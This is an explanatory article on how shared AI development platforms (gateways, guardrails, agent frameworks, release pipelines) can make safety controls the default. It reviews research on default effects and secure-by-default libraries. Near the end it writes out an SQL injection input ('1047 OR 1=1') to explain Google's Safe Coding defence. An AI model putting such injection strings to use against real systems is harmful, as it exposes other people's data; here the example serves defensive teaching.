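# Shared development infrastructure and safety defaults in AI

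## What is shared development infrastructure, and how can it make safety the default?

Shared development infrastructure is the set of tools and services that many software teams build on instead of making their own. In AI, it includes the cloud services that run models, the gateways that carry requests to them, software frameworks, test tools, and the internal systems a company uses to build and release its products. Outside providers such as Amazon and Google own some of it, and the companies whose teams use it own the rest. Either kind is a shared platform. A platform team runs it, and product teams build applications on it.

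Companies adopt shared platforms mostly to save work. These platforms matter for safety because a platform team can add a content filter, a log or a safety test once and have it reach every application on the platform. Product teams get these additions without extra work. A safety default is a protective setting that applies unless someone changes it.

This approach can fail if teams switch the filter off or build on other infrastructure, or if the filter stays on everywhere but catches very little.

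### The layers under one application

Suppose an online retailer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about their orders. A developer writes instructions for a language model and sends them, with a test question, to a model service. The provider runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer, so the retailer never holds a copy of the model. Because every request passes through the provider, it can filter and log requests for all the businesses it serves, for example by refusing to explain how to build a weapon. But it knows nothing about this retailer, so it can't judge which refunds are fair.

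The team therefore writes its own rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every question. Most teams seem to do a lot of this. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* estimates, using data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, that system prompts make up 69% of all the text sent to models. But the rules in a prompt belong to one product team, so other teams have to write them again.

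The retailer is soon using several models, a cheap one for sorting questions and a better one for answering them. This is also common. Datadog found that over 70% of organizations use three or more models. Providers differ in their filters and in what their models refuse, so the platform team puts a gateway in front of all the models. A gateway is a single service that the company's requests to AI models pass through.

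A guardrail is a runtime check that blocks or alters an AI system's inputs or outputs. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes the guardrails in a gateway sold by the internet company Cloudflare. The gateway first sends each prompt to a second, smaller model, Llama Guard, which Meta designed to detect harmful text and sort it into hazard categories. If the verdict is "unsafe", the gateway either flags the prompt and lets it through or blocks it before it reaches the main model, depending on the settings. It checks the main model's answer the same way and logs the verdicts. In Liao's example, someone asks how to steal company data without being detected. The filter classes this as a non-violent crime, and the user gets an error message. At launch, Cloudflare's guardrails worked only with text models, so they could not have checked photographs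 of broken goods that customers sent to a retailer.

Next the team wants the assistant to do things, such as look up an order or start a refund. That takes a loop: the model asks for a tool, the application runs it, and the result goes back to the model. An agent framework is a software library that supplies this loop. The model's request for a refund passes through the gateway, but the refund happens in the application's code, so the framework is a natural place to check actions. It might wait for a human to approve any refund above a certain sum. Limits on how far an agent can go alone are common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people who had built agents already in use or in pilots, and 68% of those agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

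Before launch, somebody has to check whether the assistant behaves as it should. An evaluation harness runs a set of test conversations and scores the results in a uniform way, but many teams have no tests to run in it. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams in depth and found that 75% worked without a benchmark, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. This is partly because good tests are specific to the job. A platform team can run the harness for everyone and supply tests for common hazards, but only the retailer can write the tests for its refunds.

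Finally, the code goes through the build and release pipeline, the software that assembles an application, runs checks on it and releases it to customers. The pipeline can block the release of an application that fails a test. However, a change to the model or the retrieved documents can shift an assistant's behaviour with no obvious change in the code, as Datadog points out, and a pipeline that runs only on new code will miss it. After release, a logging store collects records from all the layers. It cannot prevent a bad answer, but people can use the records to investigate one and turn it into a new test.

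| Layer | Filter | Log | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Provider's filter, the same for all its customers | Provider's record of requests | Provider tests the model before offering it |
| Gateway | One filter for every model behind it | Prompts, answers and verdicts for each application | Scoring of a sample of live traffic |
| Agent framework | Check before a tool runs | Each step and tool call | Trial runs with harmless copies of the tools |
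| Test tools | None | Scores for each version | The evaluation harness itself |
| Build and release pipeline | Refusal to release an application that lacks a required filter | Who released what, and with which score | Harness runs on every release |
| Logging store | None | Long-term storage of all the above | Past failures become new test cases |

### From advice to enforced rule

After the platform team picks a layer, it must decide how much pressure to put on application developers. If it wants every application to use the gateway's filter, for example, it has roughly five options, from least to most pressure.

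- Written advice: a page in the company handbook recommends the filter. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* does this for a whole industry, with lists of "baseline" and "recommended" practices that model providers may take or leave.
- Template: the starter project that new teams copy already has the filter wired in. Older applications get nothing, and each team owns its copy, so later fixes do not reach it automatically.
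- Opt-out default: the filter runs for every application, and a product team can turn it off in the settings.
- Default with a recorded exception: the team can still turn it off, but only through an exception, a recorded permission with a reason and somebody's name on it.
- Enforced rule: the product team has no switch. Only the platform's owner can change the setting.

Cloudflare's guardrail, as Liao describes it, falls short of the third option because the customer has to enable it, which takes "just a few clicks". An opt-out version would use the same software and take about as many clicks to disable. The two versions differ in their choice architecture, meaning how the options are arranged and, above all, which one applies when nobody chooses.

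People tend to keep default settings, whether they are good or bad. Microsoft's Azure cloud creates its AI resources with long-lived access keys already in place. These keys are convenient, but a stolen one keeps working. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of Azure organizations leave this default unchanged. The same study recommends a Google Cloud constraint that forbids the creation of one type of long-lived key. This rule is enforced, so developers cannot skip it as they could a default.

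More pressure may not always be better. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google Cloud's research programme on how organizations deliver software, favours "paved roads", ready-made workflows that are pleasant to use but not necessarily mandatory. It argues that developers build unofficial workarounds when a central team dictates rigid standards. DORA's *Platform engineering* guide likewise warns against a "golden cage" and recommends constraints that leave room for different teams' needs. This is sensible advice for developer tools in general, but it is less clearly right for safety controls, where the team with the most unusual needs may also be the one running the biggest risks.

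### A simple model of what a control prevents

Three quantities decide how much good a control on a shared platform can do. Let r be the share of development that passes through the platform, k the share of that development which keeps the control on, and e the control's effect where it is on, meaning the fraction of harm it prevents there. Then:

share of harm prevented = r × k × e

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of development passes through the platform (r = 0.6), 90% of that development keeps a default filter on (k = 0.9), and the filter stops half the harm that arises where it is on (e = 0.5). Out of every 100 units of harm, 60 arise on the platform, 54 of those arise where the filter is on, and the filter prevents 27, or 27% of the total. If the same filter were opt-in and only one team in ten turned it on (k = 0.1), it would prevent 3%.

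Because the three factors multiply, one weak factor limits the total. Even a superb filter cannot prevent more than a tenth of the harm if its platform carries only a tenth of development. Extra pressure on teams also helps only up to a point. In the example, an enforced rule would raise k from 0.9 to 1 and the share of harm prevented from 27% to 30%. But if the rule drove away enough teams to push r below 0.54, the platform would prevent less harm than it did with the softer default.

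The formula assumes that harm is spread evenly across development, which is probably not true. Suppose that the 10% of platform development with the filter off causes half of the platform's harm, because the people who most want to remove a filter are the ones it hindered. Then the filter covers only half of the platform's harm, and the total falls from 27% to 15% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). The same problem applies to r. Strictly, each share should be a share of the harm, but hardly anyone can measure that. Surveys count organizations, developers or requests instead, so the formula's results are best read as rough upper limits wherever risky users are more likely to avoid the control.

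### How much development runs on shared platforms?

Even without weighting by harm, the available figures measure r only indirectly. Most show whether an organization uses a service at all, not how much of its work goes through it.

The most recent count of cloud services comes from Datadog. In September 2026, 23% of the organizations it sampled used AI services hosted on Google Cloud, 21% used those on Amazon's AWS and 16% used those on Azure, up from 17%, 13% and 11% a year earlier. The sample consists of Datadog's own customers, who pay for monitoring software and, Datadog says, lean towards the cloud more than most. Adding the three percentages together would double-count any organization that uses more than one of these clouds. The figures also cover only AI services that cloud companies host, so they presumably leave out teams that call OpenAI directly.

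*Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports managed AI services in at least 81% of the hundreds of thousands of cloud environments Wiz examined, far above Datadog's 16 to 23%. The figures are probably compatible, because the two companies watch different customers and "managed AI services" is likely a wider category than services for running models. Counting any presence of a service also includes forgotten trials. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Wiz does not offer its figures as a measure of global adoption. The gap is mostly a reason not to treat either figure as the value of r.

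Internal platforms seem to be nearly universal, but specific practices for standardizing development are much less common. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of organizations had at least one internal platform (the executive summary says 94% at one point), and 76% had a dedicated platform team. CNCF's *State of Cloud Native Development Q1 2026* (2026), from the foundation behind much of the open-source software that runs cloud applications, reports that 88% of backend developers work with some form of standardized infrastructure, up from 80% six months before. That category is broad, however, and only 42% had a developer experience team and 41% had a unified system for building and running software.

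Who is in charge matters even more. In a smaller survey for its *Technology Radar*, CNCF (2026) asked 422 developers which description best fit their organization's approach. Only 28% chose a platform team. The largest group, 41%, said several teams supply the platform between them, and another 16% said each team picks its own tools. So DORA's 76% may have a platform team somewhere in the company, but in many companies no single team can turn on a filter for everybody.

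The same survey asked the 364 developers who were integrating AI how their organizations handle that work:

| Approach to AI work | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Separate experimentation, shared production deployment | 35% |
| Separate platform built for AI | 19% |
| Mainly outside vendors' AI platforms | 18% |
| Existing developer platform, extended to AI | 17% |
| AI teams run their own infrastructure | 5% |
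| Don't know | 5% |

Only 5% report that their AI teams work entirely on their own, which is encouraging. But the largest group shares a platform only at release. A safety test in the release pipeline would reach these developers, but a log meant to capture their experiments would not. r therefore depends on the layer, and a company can have a high r for one control and a low r for another. The respondents are also a select group, since all of them already used cloud technology and 82% lived in North America or Western Europe. Elsewhere, shared infrastructure may not run AI at all. In CNCF (2026)'s annual survey, 44% of organizations did not yet run AI workloads on Kubernetes, the standard system for running applications across many machines.

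An organization can also have a platform without controls on it. Puppet's *State of DevOps Report* (2026) found that 52% of organizations with internal developer platforms claim fully automated governance. The true figure is more likely lower than higher, because the answers are self-reported and Puppet sells infrastructure automation.

Agent frameworks are a weaker place to set safety defaults. Datadog found that their use nearly doubled, from about 9% of organizations in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 61% of deployed agents used one, but 17 of the 20 teams interviewed had written their own code instead. They wanted flexibility and simplicity, and in some cases company security policy banned the outside libraries. The survey and interview samples are both small and rely on the researchers' professional networks. Still, a guardrail in a popular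 framework would have missed most of the interviewed teams. A guardrail at the model service would have reached many more, because 17 of the 20 used closed models, and requests to those normally have to go through a service that somebody else runs.

Open-weight models remove that guarantee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access from fully closed models, which outsiders cannot use at all, to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Partnership on AI notes that once the weights are released, the original developer effectively cannot shut down what others build with them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to hundreds of models, and found that open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025, measured in tokens, the fragments of text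 that models process. Those requests could still have been filtered, because they all went through OpenRouter. Requests that people run on their own machines bypass any such filter and do not appear in a gateway's data.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. These totals are a poor indicator of scale, because small models dominate them and downloads don't measure use. SiliconANGLE reports that Wiz found 63% of companies host models themselves. Of these, 68% get at least some models through third-party software, and 18% get them only that way. A platform team may not know about a model that arrives inside another product.

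The reasons people give for running models at home suggest that harm may not be spread evenly across AI development. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines a Reddit forum for enthusiasts of local models. Many of their motives are innocent, such as privacy, consistency and lower cost. One member had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest online service would have charged $400. But some members also objected to safety filters as such, comparing a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut", and welcomed the chance to set their own standards. Wanting an unfiltered model is not evidence of bad intent, but it does suggest that development outside shared platforms differs from development inside them, and that a platform with 60% of development may well have less than 60% of the risk.

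None of these surveys reports on the in-house systems where frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) train, test and first use their models, during what Partnership on AI calls closed development. Including the labs would barely change the percentages above because there are so few of them, but they might account for more of the potential harm than all the other organizations combined, and r is unknown for them.

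## How strongly do defaults shape choices, and does the effect last?

An opt-out default is mostly a way to raise k, the share of a platform's development that leaves a control switched on. For more than thirty years, psychologists and economists have studied how much defaults raise such shares, though mostly in organ donation, pensions and shopping. They compare uptake when a choice is opt-out with uptake when it is opt-in, and call the difference the default effect.

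White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, describe an experiment by Johnson and Goldstein (2003) that asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82% chose to donate. When the default was not to donate, 42% did. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% chose to donate. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the opt-in version, which deterred people from donating even though most were willing. If developers feel the same way about a content filter, a platform team might get almost as many to use it by requiring a choice at set-up as by turning it on by default.

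### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, work with three proposed causes, which they call endorsement, ease and endowment.

Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. A developer who finds the filter on a new project set to "medium" may assume that somebody on the platform team tried all the levels and chose this one. This depends on trust, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

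Ease is the effort a developer saves by keeping the default. To change the filter, the developer may have to find the setting, work out what each level blocks and rerun the tests, all before a Friday deadline.

Endowment means that people treat the default as their reference point, and they tend to feel a loss from that point more keenly than an equal gain. If an application has always had the filter, turning it off looks like giving up protection, and a developer who suggests it will expect colleagues to ask why. If the application has never had the filter, the same developer may see it as an extra cost and a source of delay.

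Some causes of a default's effect can weaken while others persist. If the filter starts to block ordinary questions from customers, keeping it takes effort too, because somebody has to deal with the complaints, and the team has reason to doubt that "medium" was good advice. The reference point is then the only cause that still favours keeping the filter.

### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results with 73,675 participants, more than half of whom were in a single trial with German energy customers. The average effect was d = 0.68. This statistic is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average person in the opt-out group above about 75% of the opt-in group. For yes-or-no choices, the average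 difference was 27 percentage points, enough to raise uptake from 40% to 67%, for example.

That would be a large gain in k, but a platform team could not count on it. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were clearly negative. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults can also backfire. In one study listed by White and colleagues, 52% of parents accepted the HPV vaccine for their sons when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when it was not.

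Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones, perhaps because people care less about which product they get than about the environment. To test the three causes, two trained coders judged how likely each study's design was to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to carry a recommendation or represent the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, and neither did running the study in the field instead of the laboratory. Even after accounting for all these features, about 92% of the variation still reflected unexplained differences between studies.

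Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that the studies in the meta-analysis hardly varied the effort of opting out, while real institutions vary it a lot. The result for ease therefore doesn't show that effort is unimportant. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement. A platform team that replaces a simple off switch with a recorded exception is making a similar change, and the meta-analysis provides very little evidence on how well that works.

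### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that steers people without forbidding any option or much altering what the options cost. A meta-analysis of 447 effects by Mertens and colleagues (2022) found an average effect of d = 0.43 and started a continuing debate among researchers about whether nudges in general work at all.

The obvious worry is publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up a nudge that worked than one that did nothing, and journals are more likely to accept it, so the published average comes out too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of this bias. They ran it once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study:

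| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

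The last row of the table matters most for platforms. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect of information and assistance, but called the evidence on structure undecided. The analysis of all results supported an effect and no effect almost equally, while the analysis of the most precise results favoured an effect by about three to one. Structure also includes changes other than defaults, such as how much effort an option takes, so even 0.23 is not an estimate for defaults. Szaszi and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic, exempt defaults from their warning, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

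Trim and fill is a method that estimates which studies are missing from a literature and adds them back. When Szaszi and colleagues applied it to nudges in general, the average effect fell to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing studies seemed to be ones with large effects. They advise caution, since such tests can mislead when results vary this much. Still, the literature on defaults does not show the pattern that lowered the average for nudges.

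Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) object to the averaging itself in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada. They looked up the most extreme studies in the data. The largest effect on food choices (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when served bigger portions. The scientist who ran that study told them it involved no nudging. The smallest effect (d = −0.24) came from moving vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu. An average of the two would not help anyone predict the effect of a third idea. Joe and colleagues consider the effect of defaults on organ donation real and large, and they suspect that researchers now run fewer studies of defaults because the answer seems obvious.

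Replication Index's 2026 reanalysis, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, gives a different reason to doubt the corrections. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, 91% of the effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a model that centres the curve near zero must also assume many unpublished negative results. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The reanalysis averages only the effects that the models place above zero, and gets 0.26 from one model and 0.44 from the other.

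The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. The reanalysis shows that an average near zero is compatible with many nudges that work. But the positive part of a bell curve has a positive average wherever the curve is centred, so 0.26 and 0.44 mostly measure how widely effects vary. Someone trying a new nudge also can't know beforehand where on the curve its effect will fall, and the reanalysis gives no separate figure for defaults.

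Pooling more studies doesn't solve this problem. Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants. The average effect again became indistinguishable from zero after correction. A narrower comparison is more useful. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarizes a meta-analysis of 78 nudges meant to reduce meat-eating in cafeterias and restaurants. Twelve of them changed the default, and that was the only type of nudge that worked. Twelve is a small sample, but the nudges in it are roughly alike.

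The best check on publication bias in nudge research as a whole comes from government trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial by two large American nudge units, teams that test behavioural ideas on public services. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap.

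The 1.4-point figure doesn't estimate the effect of defaults either, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that changed a default. Their trials mainly tested letters and emails, and they note that institutional constraints mostly keep nudge units from changing defaults. But the 27-point average for defaults comes largely from journal articles, so a platform team should probably expect a smaller effect. Defaults do seem to have larger effects than other nudges, though their true average effect is uncertain.

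### What happened to retirement savings

Most of these studies measure a choice once, soon after people make it, but a safety default has to last as long as the application runs. The best long-term evidence comes from American 401(k) plans, which are workplace retirement accounts that employees fund from their pay. Under automatic enrolment, new employees contribute unless they opt out. In an early and much-cited study described by White and colleagues, 86% of new employees joined when the plan was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

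In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) asked how much retirement money automatic savings policies produce in the long run. Some of these researchers had done the early work that made automatic enrolment popular. They compared employees at nine firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011: 62,430 hired in the year after the change and 55,937 hired in the year before, to whom the policy never applied. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment. Two that already had it added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless they refuse. Three introduced both.

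For each employee, the researchers calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same final balance when the job ended, after any withdrawals. Automatic enrolment alone raised this rate by 0.6% of income, escalation alone by 0.2%, and the two together by 0.8%. For someone earning $50,000, automatic enrolment adds about $300 a year. The average across all nine firms was also 0.6%. If the researchers had extrapolated from the first year and assumed that 85% of employees would accept each increase, they would have estimated 2.6%.

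Much of the difference came from the employees without the default, many of whom joined the plan or raised their contributions over the following years and closed part of the gap. The early figures therefore reflected how much sooner people saved as well as how much more.

Employees were also less passive than expected. At the five firms with automatic escalation, only 40% of those still employed on the first escalation date accepted the increase. In a larger set of 21 plans, the figure was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. The earlier estimate of 85% came from a study whose data mostly showed only who had opted out in advance, so it missed people who refused when the increase was due.

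Leakage accounted for the rest. Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's matching contributions, and on average they cashed out 42% of their balances when they left. The default had enrolled people who had little wish to save, and it stopped affecting them once they changed jobs.

Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of escalation is higher elsewhere, at about 60% in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's rates, the effect of escalation alone rose to 0.9% of income and that of both policies together to 1.1%, still far below the early extrapolations. *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* (Reuter, 2024), an independent review, also reports smaller effects in the long run than in the short run, and adds that people finance some of the extra saving with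 debt. Automatic enrolment is still useful, since a gain of 0.6% of income is about a fifth of what the comparison group saved and the policy costs very little.

Software has no close equivalent of vesting rules or cash withdrawals, but teams can still opt out of a default or catch up without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at launch 90% of teams with a default filter have a filter running, compared with 10% of teams without the default. The default seems to raise filter use by 80 percentage points. Two years later, some teams with the default have switched the filter off, lowering that group's figure to 70%. Some teams without the default have added filters after a complaint or an embarrassing answer, raising their group's figure to 40%. The difference is now 30 points. A platform team that looked only at its own dashboard would see 70% and attribute all of it to the default.

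A default may also lower the choices of people who would have chosen a higher setting themselves. Choi and colleagues suspect this happened at one of the nine firms. Its default contribution, 5% of pay, was the highest of the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, but its employees had already been good savers. After a year, more of the automatically enrolled employees were contributing than in the comparison group, but average contributions were only slightly higher. Similarly, a careful team that would have picked a "strict" filter could end up keeping a default of "medium".

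### From savers to engineers

Engineers differ from the people in these studies in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect of defaults. They often work to deadlines, which should make defaults stronger. White and colleagues ran four experiments in which people chose whether to donate money, and the default mattered much more when people decided quickly. With more time, its effect was trivial or absent. But in some of these experiments the short time was two seconds, and the donation in the first was ten cents. Those conditions may slightly resemble setting up a new project in a hurry, but they don't resemble working for months with a filter that rejects customers' questions.

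Defaults seem to influence experts too. Joe and colleagues mention a study in which defaults had large effects on whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. Doctors know a great deal about this choice, though they may not much mind which version the patient gets. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a meta-analysis, found that nudging clinicians to talk with patients about what the patients want from treatment roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation. However, the likely result of any new study ranged from a large reduction in the odds to a more than fortyfold increase, and none of the randomized trials had a low risk of bias. The review also covers nudges in general, so it is weak evidence about defaults.

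Strong preferences are a bigger problem for defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues expected them to weaken defaults but lacked the data to test this. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option, and that nudges work about equally well on snap and considered decisions. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the experiments on decision time.

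In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied a pension plan with an unusually high default that was probably a poor choice for most employees. After a year, only 25% were still on it, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed had incomes about a third lower than would normally be expected at their contribution rate. They were apparently the people who found it hardest to make an active choice, rather than those the default suited best.

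If engineers behave similarly, they will tend to keep a default control they barely notice, such as a log that doesn't burden the product team. They will be more likely to turn off a filter that slows the application or blocks legitimate requests, though small teams with little time may keep even a badly chosen default. In both cases, a first-month count would be a poor guide to k a year later.

The 27-point figure and the 40% acceptance rate can't be used to predict what developers will do, because developers usually decide as a team, can reverse the decision at any time and may have to explain it to a manager. Almost all organizations leave Azure's default access keys in place, which suggests that professionals can be very passive, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have chosen the keys anyway. Experiments on programmers give better evidence of how defaults affect developers.

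## Does secure-by-default software prevent developers' mistakes?

Password storage suits such experiments because the task is common and specialists broadly agree on how to do it. An application should never store a password as the user typed it. It should add a salt, a random string that makes identical passwords look different, and then hash the result, turning it into a code that is impractical to reverse. Anyone who steals the database then gets the codes rather than the passwords.

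Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to a working day to write the code that registers new users of an imaginary social network. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely. The other half thought the study was about how easy certain Java tools were to use. In each half, five students worked with Spring, a web framework with a ready-made function for protecting passwords, and five with JSF, a framework without one. The researchers scored the code out of seven and counted six or more as secure:

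| Instruction | Spring (ready-made function) | JSF (no such function) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to store passwords securely | 3 of 5 secure | 1 of 5 secure |
| Not told | 0 of 5 secure | 0 of 5 secure |

None of the ten students without the instruction protected the passwords, even though five of them had Spring's function available and could explain hashing in an interview afterwards. One student who had the instruction but couldn't explain hashing or salting correctly still got a secure score by using Spring's function, although the rest of the code did not work. The function could make up for missing knowledge, but only when the student had a reason to look for it.

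With five students in each group, the gap between three and one may be chance, and a second JSF student missed the threshold by half a point. The effect of the instruction is better established. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues extended the experiment in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*. In that study, 14 of 20 students with the instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of 20 without it.

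Professionals might do better than students, so Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues studied freelancers in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). According to the security company Sophos, they hired 43, paid half €100 and half €200, and asked anyone who delivered plain-text passwords to store them securely. According to *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), the freelancers, like the students, did not consider security unless prompted. In that paper's own experiment, only 38% of developers hashed the passwords and 14% salted them. Asking developers to write a specification first made their code only slightly more secure.

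These experiments show that opt-in protection achieves little when nobody asks for it, but they don't test a secure default. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a popular framework that protected passwords unless the developer opted out, and found none. They suspect this is because a framework can hardly stop developers from saving whatever text they like. The closest evidence they cite comes from a contest in which nine professional teams had 30 hours to build a web application. Finifter and Wagner later examined the code and found that the frameworks' automatic protections generally prevented flaws, but that the developers had not used the available support for storing passwords.

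### What simpler libraries achieved

Encryption allows a closer test because some encryption libraries use secure settings by default. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues emailed about 50,000 Python programmers who had shared code on GitHub, and 256 completed the study with valid answers. The researchers randomly assigned each programmer one of five libraries, with some weighting to balance the groups. The study used an imaginary app for volunteers who document pollution and human trafficking. Powerful people might seize the volunteers' devices, so every programmer had a reason to think about security. The study therefore measures how much a library helps developers who already care about security.

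Three of the five libraries (cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl) were designed to be easy to use, and they give developers fewer settings to get wrong. PyCrypto, the most popular of the five, and M2Crypto leave more choices to the developer. The table gives results for symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and each figure is a library's odds divided by PyCrypto's. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

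| Library | Odds that the code worked | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2* |
| cryptography.io | 1.7* | 19 |
| Keyczar | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6* | 11 |

All three simpler libraries did much better than PyCrypto on security. PyCrypto did worse partly because it defaulted to ECB, an insecure encryption mode, when participants did not specify one.

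Keyczar has the best figure for security, but most participants could not get it to work. Its 37 users were given 91 tasks in total, counting both kinds of encryption. They produced 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure, so only a fifth of the tasks ended in code that worked and was secure. Acar and colleagues point out that developers who give up on Keyczar might turn to PyCrypto, which participants liked better. In the simple model, Keyczar has a high e and would probably have a low k.

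Good documentation and ready-made examples mostly helped people write code that worked. They did not make up for the security problems of a complicated library, and bad examples did harm. Eleven people using PyCrypto chose DES, a weak cipher that the library's documentation discourages. Nine of them had relied on blog posts or forum answers containing insecure code, which apparently influenced them more than the official warning.

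A simple library also helped much less with tasks that its simple part didn't cover. In cryptography.io, an easy upper layer covers symmetric encryption. For asymmetric encryption, where one key locks the data and another unlocks it, developers had to use a lower layer with many open choices. The odds of a secure solution with cryptography.io were 19 times those with PyCrypto for symmetric encryption, but only about one and a half times for asymmetric encryption. The hardest task was checking the certificate a server uses to prove its identity, and no developer did it securely with any library. In 78 of 396 working solutions, the developer believed that insecure code was secure.

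Participants using Keyczar and M2Crypto were also more likely to quit. Those who persisted may have been more capable, which would make these two libraries look better than they are. This can't explain the result for cryptography.io, since exactly as many people finished its symmetric tasks as finished PyCrypto's. But the study compares whole libraries, including their documentation, so it doesn't measure exactly how much of the gain came from safe settings.

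### How Safe Coding blocks SQL injection

Naiakshina and colleagues suggest exploring the stricter remedy of removing the less secure options from libraries. Google has done something similar on a large scale with a method it calls Safe Coding. Kern (2025) uses the example of SQL injection, one of the most common and dangerous software flaws, to explain the method in *Safe Coding*.

SQL is the language in which applications send queries to databases. Suppose the online retailer's application looks up an order by attaching whatever the customer types to the end of a query:

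`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + input`

When software inserts a user's input directly into a database query, a customer who types `1047` gets order 1047, but an attacker who types `1047 OR 1=1` gets every order. The database treats the extra text as part of the command, and 1=1 is true for every order. The standard advice is to put a question mark in the query where the input belongs and send the input separately, so that the database handles it only as a value. But a developer who knows this can still forget to do it in one query out of thousands.

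The database function has no way to catch the mistake. It receives a finished string of characters, with no record of which ones the developer wrote and which ones a customer typed. Safe Coding adds that record by means of types, the labels with which a programming language keeps different kinds of value apart. It works like this:

1. The platform team creates a new type, TrustedSqlString, for text that is safe to use as a query.
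2. Only a few functions can produce a TrustedSqlString. They accept text that a developer wrote into the program itself, or text from a trusted source such as a configuration file. None of them accepts an ordinary string, which might contain a customer's input.
3. The platform team wraps the database function in a new one that takes only a TrustedSqlString.
4. The compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable application, checks the types. If a developer passes an ordinary string to the new function, the compiler reports an error and there is no application to release.
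5. An automated check blocks the old database function everywhere else, with an error message that points to the safe replacement. A team that really needs the old function has to ask security experts, who review the code before adding it to a central list of exceptions.

The compiler accepts the version with the question mark and rejects the one with the attached input. This rule is enforced for nearly all developers, and Kern says it is tolerable only if they almost never need the forbidden function. The platform team therefore has to supply safe replacements that cover practically everything its developers want to do.

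A check while the program runs can prevent some dangers without a new type. For example, before a program reads the tenth item of a list, it can confirm that the list has at least ten items and stop if it doesn't. A query is harder to check because its safety depends on where the text came from. An AI system's answer is harder still because whether it is harmful depends on its meaning.

### One framework instead of every application

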